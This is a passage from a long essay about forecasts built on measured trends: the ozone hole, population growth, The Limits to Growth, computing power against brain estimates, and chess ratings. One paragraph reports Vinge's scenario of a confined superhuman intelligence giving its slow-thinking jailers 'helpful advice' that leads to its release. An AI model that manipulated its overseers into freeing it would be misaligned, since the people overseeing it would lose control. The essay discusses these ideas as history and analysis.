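Molina and Rowland had not predicted this pattern. They had considered only reactions between gases, and wrote that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles in the stratosphere, which turned out to be essential. In winter the air over Antarctica gets colder than −80°C and thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into an active form, and when sunlight returns in spring the chlorine destroys about 1 per cent of the ozone a day. Farman's team had blamed chlorine and extreme cold but proposed different chemistry. Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the clouds were involved, and an aircraft expedition confirmed it in 1987.

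Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator for the ozone treaty, described another surprise in his Senate testimony. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 before it had any visible effect on ozone (Benedick, 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Anyone who extrapolated the Halley record in 1972 would have predicted no change. A flat series is reassuring only if the harm grows in step with its cause, and here it did not. The flat years also nearly ended the team's record. According to *Ozone hole 25 years* (2010), Shanklin thought they were lucky that funding pressures had not closed the programme.

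### What happened to the satellite data

A small British team published first, even though NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since 1978. The usual story, which Benedick repeated to the Senate, is that computers rejected the low readings as errors and nobody saw them until later.

NASA's software converted measurements of ultraviolet light into an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals between 200 and 650 DU. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them as doubtful but left them in the files. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin Schmidt (2017) gives the cut-off as 180 DU.

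Processing was also many months behind, so the team did not get to the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team noticed the problem within hours. It first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, and then checked the readings against those from the South Pole station, which had reported a normal value of about 300 DU. But the station's staff had been reading the wrong channels on their instrument, and they later withdrew the figures. The Halley readings would have settled the question, but they were not in the international data books that NASA used. New South Pole data from October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference.

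Joseph Farman was less forgiving, saying in an interview quoted in the comments under Gavin Schmidt's article that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of that October's data and "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters have a reason to defend their team, but the abstract shows that NASA had recognised the low values as real before the British paper appeared. Shanklin had given NASA an earlier chance to check in October 1983, when he wrote to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data.

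Satellites had occasionally recorded values around 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970, so Shanklin's low readings would not have been surprising by themselves, according to Bhartia and McPeters. The surprise was the decline over many years, which only a long, consistent record could show.

### A graph and a map

The British team designed its graph to be striking. In *A visual history of the ozone hole*, the historian Grevsmühl (2017) found that an early draft had a much wider time axis, and that narrowing it made the fall in ozone look steeper. The team also plotted CFC levels upside down, so that they appeared to fall along with the ozone. It was reasonable to guess that CFCs were causing the ozone loss, but the matching trends did not prove it.

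Grevsmühl compares the graph to the Keeling curve because both relied on nearly unbroken measurements by a consistent method. Scientists reacted quickly to the ozone graph, but few newspapers noticed. The public response came after NASA's team showed a satellite map of the low-ozone region in August 1985. Rowland borrowed a copy and gave it to the New York Times, which published it that November. People then began to talk about an "ozone hole".

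The ozone hole is a region of thinned ozone, not an actual hole. Scientists now measure it as the area where ozone is below 220 DU, a chosen threshold much like 400 ppm for carbon dioxide. But the map made a gradual loss look like an object with a size and an edge. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002) cites an observation that the American public had become aware of the ozone hole while it was only beginning to notice the greenhouse effect.

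### Did the hole produce the treaty?

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the story, in which scientists found a hole and governments then decided to act:

| Date | Event | Was the Antarctic loss public? |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the mechanism | No |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | No |
| March 1985 | Countries sign the Vienna Convention, which promises research and cooperation but no cuts | No |
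| May 1985 | The British team reports the loss at Halley Bay | Yes |
| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of CFCs by 1999 | Yes, but the cause was still disputed |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports ozone losses over the northern hemisphere and blames CFCs for the Antarctic hole | Yes |
| June 1990 | Countries agree to end the use of CFCs by 2000 | Yes |

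People who have studied or worked on the treaty disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to it. Benedick thinks it contributed little. He says that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have natural causes, and that the case for controls rested on "unproven scientific theories". Bhartia and McPeters agree that the hole "arguably" did not directly influence the signing, but they think it made the public and policymakers much more willing to accept the phase-out.

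*Ozone hole 25 years*, a blog post by someone who had interviewed many of the scientists, takes the opposite view. In 1985 the models were predicting less and less ozone loss, and few people expected the Vienna Convention to lead to a binding treaty. Then the hole appeared and "changed the whole game". UKRI, the British research funding agency, goes further, saying the research "led directly" to the Montreal Protocol, but it has an obvious interest in making that claim.

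The sources also disagree about how hard the decision was. The blog post quotes Shanklin's view that manufacturers were willing to make substitutes after some initial resistance, and that nobody was asking the public to change its way of life. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), which consulted the ozone historian Ted Parson, replies that there were no economically viable substitutes when governments passed the regulations. It also says there was already a solid scientific consensus, which is hard to reconcile with Benedick's description of models that gave different answers each time someone refined them. Most of this difference probably arises because scientists agreed that CFCs destroy ozone but disagreed about how much.

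Benedick is a reliable witness to the arguments that delegates used, but less reliable on what they would have conceded if newspapers had not been printing maps of the hole. That can't be tested, and he had reason to present the treaty as an act of foresight. The later decisions are easier to explain. Within three years of agreeing to halve the use of CFCs, governments agreed to end it. In between, they had learned that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss and that ozone was falling over their own countries. Substitutes also improved during those years, so the new measurements may not fully explain the change.

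The ozone loss is now slowly reversing. The 2025 Antarctic hole peaked at 22.86 million square kilometres, according to *NASA and NOAA Rank the 2025 Antarctic Ozone Hole as the Fifth* (2025), compared with 28.4 million in 2000 and 2003.

### Population: a good trend and a bad forecast

Censuses had made world population growth one of the best-established trends of the 1960s. According to United Nations estimates, there were about 2.5 billion people in 1950 and 3.5 billion in 1968. The population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years.

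Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, based *The Population Bomb* (1968) on this growth. He wrote the book with his wife Anne, although only his name was on the cover. It opens with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

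A population of 3.5 billion that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches about 5.4 billion after 22 years. The actual figure for 1990 was about 5.3 billion, so Ehrlich was nearly right about the trend over that period. But the famines of the 1970s killed a few million people, not the hundreds of millions he had forecast. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 had killed far more, at least 15 million. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to about 9 in 1990.

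The inference from more people to less food proved wrong. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's cereal harvest rose from about 1.15 billion tonnes in 1968 to 1.95 billion in 1990, an increase of about 70 per cent, while population grew by about 50 per cent. Farmers used only slightly more land. They got more from each field by planting short, high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice with more fertiliser and irrigation. India, which Ehrlich had thought might never feed itself, increased its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

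The Ehrlichs later defended the book. In *The Population Explosion* (1990), they estimated that at least 200 million people, mostly children, had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. This is a serious point about chronic hunger, which still affects more than 600 million people. But such deaths were already common in 1968, and the book had predicted that the death rate would rise. The Ehrlichs also said critics had mistaken their scenarios for predictions. That is fair for the imagined futures in the middle of the book, but the opening page contains a plain forecast.

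The warning about CFCs helped to prevent the disaster it described, but the dates do not support the same defence of Paul Ehrlich's warning about food in The Population Bomb. Norman Borlaug began breeding the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. Borlaug himself worried about population growth and said that the new crops had only bought time, so Ehrlich was not foolish to be afraid. But he mistakenly treated crop yields as almost fixed when they were already rising.

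In 1980 the economist Julian Simon proposed a test of a similar claim, that population growth makes raw materials scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and bet that their prices, after inflation, would be higher in 1990. The world gained more than 800 million people in that decade, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The result was weaker evidence than Simon's admirers believed, because metal prices swing widely. Economists who later checked every ten-year period of the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won in most of them.

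People who trust a measured trend can do damage if they are mistaken about how it leads to harm. During India's state of emergency, the government sterilised about 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force. India's family planning programme was much older than Ehrlich's book, and the politicians who ran the campaign had their own motives. But fear of population growth, which was also widespread among foreign donors, made such measures easier to justify.

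### When the trend itself changed

Over a longer period, the population trend did not continue either. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent, mainly because women on average have fewer than half as many children as they did then. If growth had stayed at 2 per cent from 1968, there would be about 11 billion people in 2026 instead of about 8.3 billion.

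The most extreme extrapolation came from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who published a paper in *Science* in 1960 with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They noticed that the growth rate had itself been rising for centuries as the population grew, and fitted the historical data with

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula gives 5.0 billion for 1990, slightly below the real figure, and 10.9 billion for 2010, when the real figure was 7 billion. On the date in the title it gives infinity. The paper was partly a joke, but the curve matched many centuries of data and stayed close for another thirty years. A good fit to the past could not tell anyone when families would start having fewer children.

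### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) tried to describe explicitly how growth leads to harm. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, connected population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. For example, more industry used up resources faster. As resources became scarcer, extracting them took more capital, which left less capital for growing food.

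In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, output rose until resources became too expensive to extract. Industry and food production then collapsed, and population began to fall around the middle of the twenty-first century. Other runs assumed more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth. The book presented its graphs as general tendencies rather than exact predictions for any year.

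Critics often say that the book predicted the world would run out of oil by 1992. That claim comes from a table that calculated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows by a fraction r a year, they last

ln(1 + rs) / r

years. For oil, s was 31 and r was 0.039, which gives 20 years. But the same table also gave the answer for five times the known reserves, which was 50 years. The defence is right that this was a calculation and not a forecast. It still shows the weakness of known reserves as a proxy for the oil in the ground, because companies search for more when they expect to need it. Proven reserves were about 455 billion barrels in the book's table and are about 1,700 billion today, after half a century of heavy use.

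The deeper objection was that the measured trends were real but many of the links between them were not based on data. The economist William Nordhaus called his 1973 review of World3's predecessor *Measurement without Data*. A group at the University of Sussex found that the collapse depended on assumptions about technology. In the model, steady improvements of one or two per cent a year in finding resources and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

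In 2008 Graham Turner, at Australia's national research agency, found that thirty years of data matched the standard run better than the runs with advanced technology or deliberate limits. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data in 2021 and found the closest match with two other runs, one with twice the resources and one with rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both, but only the run with twice the resources ends in a steep collapse.

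These comparisons show that the book was a much better guide to the following decades than its reputation suggests. They provide little evidence about the collapse, because the runs resemble each other during growth and separate only when the limits take effect. In the standard run, industrial output and food per person turn down in the early decades of this century, but neither has done so yet. In the run with twice the resources, the downturn comes later, so the data up to 2026 cannot rule it out.

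## Computing power as a measured trend in warnings about machines

Early warnings about thinking machines used no trend data. But computers were getting faster and cheaper at a measurable rate, and from the 1970s several writers used that trend to forecast when machines would match the human brain. Like *The Limits to Growth*, these forecasts combined good data on a trend with guesses about where it would lead.

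### What Moore counted

An integrated circuit holds many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but beyond a certain number, so many circuits come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the lowest cost came at about 50 components. Moore found that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

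According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, and extended it about twice as far as his data reached. The growth did continue, though in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. People later used "Moore's law" loosely for the growth of processor speed and of computing power per dollar, which rose along with the number of components for decades.

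Moore wrote about home computers, automatic controls for cars and whether dense circuits would overheat, but not about intelligent machines. To predict when one would be built from his count of components per chip, someone had to estimate how much computing a brain does and assume that a machine with that much power could be made to think.

### The price of an artificial brain

In his 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, Good estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons at $10 each would cost about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, which was then $280 million, so the estimated cost was about 360 times the money he thought might be available.

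Good did not say how fast the price was falling. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the price of a transistor had dropped about tenfold every five years. If artificial neurons had become cheaper at that rate, the machine would have come within Good's budget in about 13 years, around 1977. With a trend line, Good could have given a date that people could check, though it would have been wrong.

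Moravec (1976), then a student at Stanford University, made a calculation of this kind in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond. That makes 40 trillion changes a second, which he took to be about a million times the capacity of a PDP-10, the large computer that AI laboratories used. A small machine nearly as powerful could be bought for about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He expected the price of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years and by another factor of 10 in the five after that, which would reduce the cost to $1 million by 1986.

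This was faster than his own price curve. At a tenfold fall every five years, the cost would have been $10 million in 1986 and would not have reached $1 million until 1991. He added the extra factor of ten because he expected a boom in cheap processors. Moravec wanted AI researchers to admit that their computers were far too weak and to get better ones, and did not intend this as a warning.

### How much computing does a brain do?

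No instrument can measure the brain's computing power, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated it from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10¹³ instructions a second.

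Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate. For an upper one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted every signal between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 connections each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). If computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, the higher estimate delays the date by only 15 to 20 years. Bostrom assumed faster growth, with a doubling every 12 to 18 months. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 trillion operations a second, he expected computers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

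Carbon dioxide rises much more steadily, so a mistake about the dangerous level matters more. If the danger begins 300 ppm above today's level and the estimate was 100 ppm, that threefold error changes the date by 80 years at 2.5 ppm a year.

The forecast date for computers matching the human brain can depend more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1990, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS, Moravec's estimate for the brain, takes between 26 and 27 doublings. That would happen in about 2017 with a doubling every 12 months, 2030 with one every 18 months, and 2043 with one every 24 months. By Moravec's account, computers had improved at all three rates at some time since the Second World War.

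Some experts' estimates of the brain's computing power also differed by much more than a factor of 1,000. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a workshop in August 1992 where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of 10 billion. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 50 to 66 years at 18 to 24 months each.

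### Promise and danger from the same curve

Moravec's 1998 chart is probably the closest thing to a Keeling curve in this field. It covers 150 computers and calculators from 1900 to 1997 and shows how much computing power, in millions of instructions per second, $1,000 would buy. That amount rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense only when it cost less than a person. He expected homes to have computers powerful enough for such a machine before 2030.

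Many engineers expected the growth to stop sooner. Moravec replied that others had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, and that progress had then sped up. Bostrom was more cautious and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, even though chipmakers used it to plan their products. Those companies were trying to keep the computing trend going, whereas the rise in carbon dioxide is an unintended result of burning coal.

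The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted nearly the same quantity as Moravec. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was by then doubling every year. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) estimated that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) gave his figure as 10¹⁶, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020.

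Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, when he expected what he called the singularity. Computerwoche, a German trade magazine, describes this as the point when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. The research group AI Impacts has reconstructed the reasoning in his 2005 book. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as many as all living human brains perform together. The world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times that $1,000. AI Impacts concludes that the date comes largely from extrapolating hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

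| Writer | Trend | Estimate for the brain | Date | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | none, only a price of $10 per artificial neuron | 5 billion neurons in the cortex | ultraintelligent machine before 2001 | mostly promise |
| Moravec, 1976 | price of a transistor | about a million PDP-10s | hardware for $1 million by 1986 | promise |
| Moravec, 1988 | cost of computing | 10¹³ operations a second | hardware in a supercomputer before 2010 and a personal computer by 2030 | promise |
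| Vinge, 1993 | general progress in hardware | none of his own | superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | danger |
| Moravec, 1998 | MIPS per $1,000 | 10¹⁴ | hardware in a home computer before 2030 | promise |
| Bostrom, 1998 | speed of the fastest computers | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | hardware between 2004 and 2024 | feasibility, with some danger |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | computing speed per dollar | 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | hardware for $1,000 by about 2020, human-level AI by 2029 | promise |

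People who warned about machines could point to the measured growth of computing power, but most of those who used that trend were not giving a warning. Good thought the machine would be worth a fortune to the world, "although the sign is uncertain". Moravec compared the growth of computing to a flood that would eventually cover every human skill, and proposed that people build arks and learn to live at sea. A reader who disagreed with Kurzweil about the balance of "promise and peril" still endorsed his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and called it optimistic. Arrhenius and Callendar had been just as hopeful about carbon dioxide.

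Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the trend in a warning. He predicted that the human era would end soon after the first superhuman intelligence appeared, and he considered the physical extinction of humanity possible. The hardware trend gave him only the date, and his case for danger rested on the difficulty of controlling such an intelligence. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to their release. He also thought bans would fail, because anyone who obeyed one would lose out to a competitor who did not. Bostrom too expected people to build superintelligent machines even without a guarantee that they would be harmless. These arguments do not depend on Moravec's chart, and a reader could accept every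 point on it and still reject them.

Vinge said what he would expect to see if he was wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most people thought, hardware would improve more slowly in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. This prediction made his warning easier to test than Good's, though a slowdown could have had other causes.

### Does ability follow hardware?

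A computer as powerful as a brain does nothing without a program, and a hardware trend does not show when somebody will write one. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's supervisor, made this objection within weeks of Moravec's 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough.

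McCarthy also suggested a test, since a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one given enough time and memory. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, to process one picture as fully as the human visual system does, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate humanlike vision on a single picture.

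Moravec's partial answer in the essay was that researchers find good methods by trial and error, and that faster machines let them try more methods. Someone who waits two days for each result can't compare many programs, so a slow computer slows the search for the right program even if it is fast enough to run that program. McCarthy accepted that the shortest route to AI might well include a millionfold increase in computing power.

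By 1998 Moravec also had a historical argument. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI made disappointing progress. Moravec explained that AI researchers had not benefited from the growth. As budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, they bought cheaper machines, and the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which he rated as barely that of an insect's brain. From 1990 it doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Computer chess, which had kept its access to the largest machines, had improved throughout.

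If this is right, Moore's law was the wrong trend to use from 1960 to 1990 to judge how close thinking machines were. The chess comparison is good evidence because chess programmers had the same general ideas about AI as everyone else but much more computing power. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may have been unusually easy to solve with speed.

Moravec also tried to connect particular amounts of power to particular abilities. From thirty years of computer vision, he listed what robots could do:

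| Power | Ability |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | follow a white line |
| 10 MIPS | follow complex grey patches, as early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | follow roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | get a coarse sense of the space around them |
| 10,000 MIPS | find objects in clutter |

This is a little like Arrhenius's rule that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming. Here each tenfold increase in computing power adds another skill. The link from carbon dioxide to warming is much stronger, however, because physicists could calculate it from laboratory measurements. Their estimates varied but were all in degrees, other scientists could repeat the steps, and better measurements exposed mistakes such as Ångström's.

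Moravec had no unit of ability, so he could not calculate how much another 1,000 MIPS would add. He compiled the list from existing programs, and methods had improved over the same years as computers, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. He admitted that "the data fades" after 10,000 MIPS, which is one ten-thousandth of his estimate for a whole brain.

Moravec's forecasts allow a rough check. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in power over the next decade to make reptile-like machines possible. In 2004 he reported that SEEGRID, a company, was building vehicles that navigated by sight using about 1,000 MIPS. This matched his list, which gives robots a coarse sense of space at that level, but he rated the vehicles' brainpower at about a guppy's.

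The dispute continued long after computers passed the first estimates for the brain. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a more elaborate version of the method and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would transform the world by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that people cannot infer how much computing power an AI will need from the brain's, because that depends on how well they understand how to build one. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did and, like McCarthy, was not arguing that it must be far away. His paper is an invented dialogue in which Moravec predicts strong AI for around 2010. This is unfair to Moravec's 1988 book, which gave that date only for the hardware, in a $10 million supercomputer.

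### How the dates look in 2026

Bostrom's hardware dates were right. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, above his lower estimate. In June 2018 another IBM machine, Summit, passed the upper one. Moravec's 1998 forecast was also fairly accurate. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 for $1,999, about $1,000 in 1998 money, performs roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The rest of the computer costs extra, and a calculation on a graphics card is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but his forecast allowed until 2030 to reach that level.

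Other hardware forecasts were too early. Moravec had hoped that $1 million would buy a trillion operations a second in 1986. Judging by the price of a cheap supercomputer he describes, that much computing power still cost about $600,000 in 2004, so his forecast was probably more than ten years off. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. A good graphics card that year provided roughly 1/200 of that per dollar, because the yearly doubling of the late 1990s had not lasted.

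The forecasts about intelligence are harder to score. Good was wrong to think that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive by 2000. Vinge's period runs to 2030, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, and Bostrom's paper made a case that superintelligence would arrive by 2033, though in 2008 he put the chance below 50 per cent. In December 2026 these dates look far more plausible than they did to most people when they were published. AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations and write much of the world's new software. They do not yet surpass people at everything, and many ordinary physical jobs are still difficult for robots. Moravec had expected roughly this order, with theorem proving among the abilities machines would match early and hand-eye coordination among the last.

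A forecaster can predict a date well without understanding how the machines will work. Bostrom expected programmers to copy the brain's own learning rules, which he guessed neuroscientists would know well enough by about 2012. He thought that backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by using its errors to adjust its connections, would not work well for large networks, but modern AI uses it to train enormous ones. Good's date was much worse, but he was closer on the design, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel and learned from experience.

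The successful forecasts do not prove that ability follows hardware. The same method produced dates from the 1980s to the 2040s, depending on the estimate for the brain, the doubling time and the assumed budget for a computer, so some were likely to prove accurate. Most of the estimates were also for the computing needed to run a humanlike mind, while much of the computing behind modern AI goes into training. Moravec did foresee that factories might train robots on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own.

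The clearest milestone for anyone judging the forecasts at the time came in 2005, when the supercomputer Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. A believer in the forecasts could attribute this to AI researchers not having the use of that computer, while a sceptic could say that hardware had never been the main obstacle. Measurements of computing power could not settle which explanation was right, and Bostrom had already remarked in 2000 that progress in software was "more difficult to quantify".

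## Chess ratings and speech error rates: machine progress that was measured

In a few fields, researchers had been measuring the progress of software for decades. Chess programs had ratings from 1967, and speech recognition programs had published error rates from the late 1980s. Both series measured what machines could do, so they tracked the ability that Turing and Good had warned about more closely than Moravec's chart of computing power did.

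### How a chess rating works

The chess rating scale is named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who designed it for the US Chess Federation. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The world chess federation, FIDE, gives this formula in *Some comments on the Rating system*. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 76 per cent, which matches the official table in the regulations (FIDE, 2023). After a game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 10, a player with a 200-point lead gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss.

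A chess rating measures a player against rated human players, much as Keeling's analyser measured air against reference gases. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so its predictions would stay the same if everyone's rating rose by 50 points. Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that FIDE's ratings and those of national federations have drifted apart, while general rating inflation is suspected but unproven.

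### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first program to play people in a tournament. It scored half a point in five games and received a provisional rating of 1239. Its rating soon rose, and the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* lists it as 1400 in 1967, the level of a good high-school player.

Hans Berliner, whose team at Carnegie Mellon University built the chess machine Hitech, put Mac Hack at about 1440. His *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988) also gives ratings for the machines that followed. The ratings for the 1990s come from L. Stephen Coles's *Computer Chess*, in Dr. Dobb's magazine, and from a chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998). The last two columns of this table are new calculations, made by extending a straight line from Mac Hack's 1440 in 1967 through each later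 rating to 2785, Bobby Fischer's peak rating and the highest anyone reached before Garry Kasparov.

| Program | Year | Rating | Source | Points gained per year since 1967 | Line reaches 2785 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.x, early versions | about 1973 | about 1600 | Berliner | 27 | 2017 |
| Chess 4.6 | 1977 | about 1900 | Berliner | 46 | 1996 |
| Belle | 1983 | 2203 | Berliner | 48 | 1995 |
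| Hitech | 1988 | 2405 | Berliner | 46 | 1996 |
| Deep Thought II | 1993 | over 2550 | Dr. Dobb's | 43 | 1998 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | over 2700 | Moravec | at least 42 | |

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in May 1997. Extending any trend line from 1977 onwards would have predicted the date of this win to within about two years. Cheap machines improved at a similar pace. According to the Computer History Museum's *Micros Become Masters*, the program Sargon was rated 1736 on a 1980 microprocessor, and its successor Sargon V was rated 2276 on a personal computer in 1991, a gain of 49 points a year.

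A line drawn in 1973 would have given a date twenty years too late, and that date would have depended heavily on the starting point. Starting from Mac Hack's provisional rating of 1239 gives 1993, while starting from 1500, near the top of the published figures for 1967, gives 2044. Later lines depend less on the starting point, but they mix American ratings with Fischer's international rating. A mismatch of 100 points between the two scales would move the date by about two years.

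Some of the accuracy was luck. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½, which implies a rating about 58 points above Kasparov's. With only six games, the standard error of that figure is about 100 points, so an equally strong machine could easily have lost.

At least two people published such a forecast before the event. Berliner calculated a gain of about 45 points a year and expected a computer to be world champion by 1998 if the pace continued. In 1994, Coles fitted one line to the ratings of the best programs, rising 40 points a year, and another to those of the best humans, rising 2 points a year. The lines crossed in 1997 at about 2820. But Coles set this forecast aside because IBM was planning a machine with 1,000 processors, which people guessed would have a rating of 3400, and suggested that the champion might lose in 1994. The champion lost in 1997, the year the lines crossed.

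Extrapolation also did better than most expert opinion. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a computer champion within ten years. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Extending Berliner's figures in a straight line that year would have given a date in the mid-1990s.

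### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not, and that their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Other researchers joined later.

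Levy's rating was about 2380. To reach that from 1440 in ten years, programs would have had to gain 94 points a year, about twice their actual rate. McCarthy could not have known this in 1968, because only one program had a rating.

Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½. The result was closer than the ratings suggested, since a program rated 1900 should have scored about a third of a point in six games against him. Levy wrote afterwards that his opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. In 1973 he had been confident of winning even if the bet ran ten years longer. The line drawn through Chess 4.6 reaches his rating in 1987, and he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in December 1989.

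### Why the chess line was so straight

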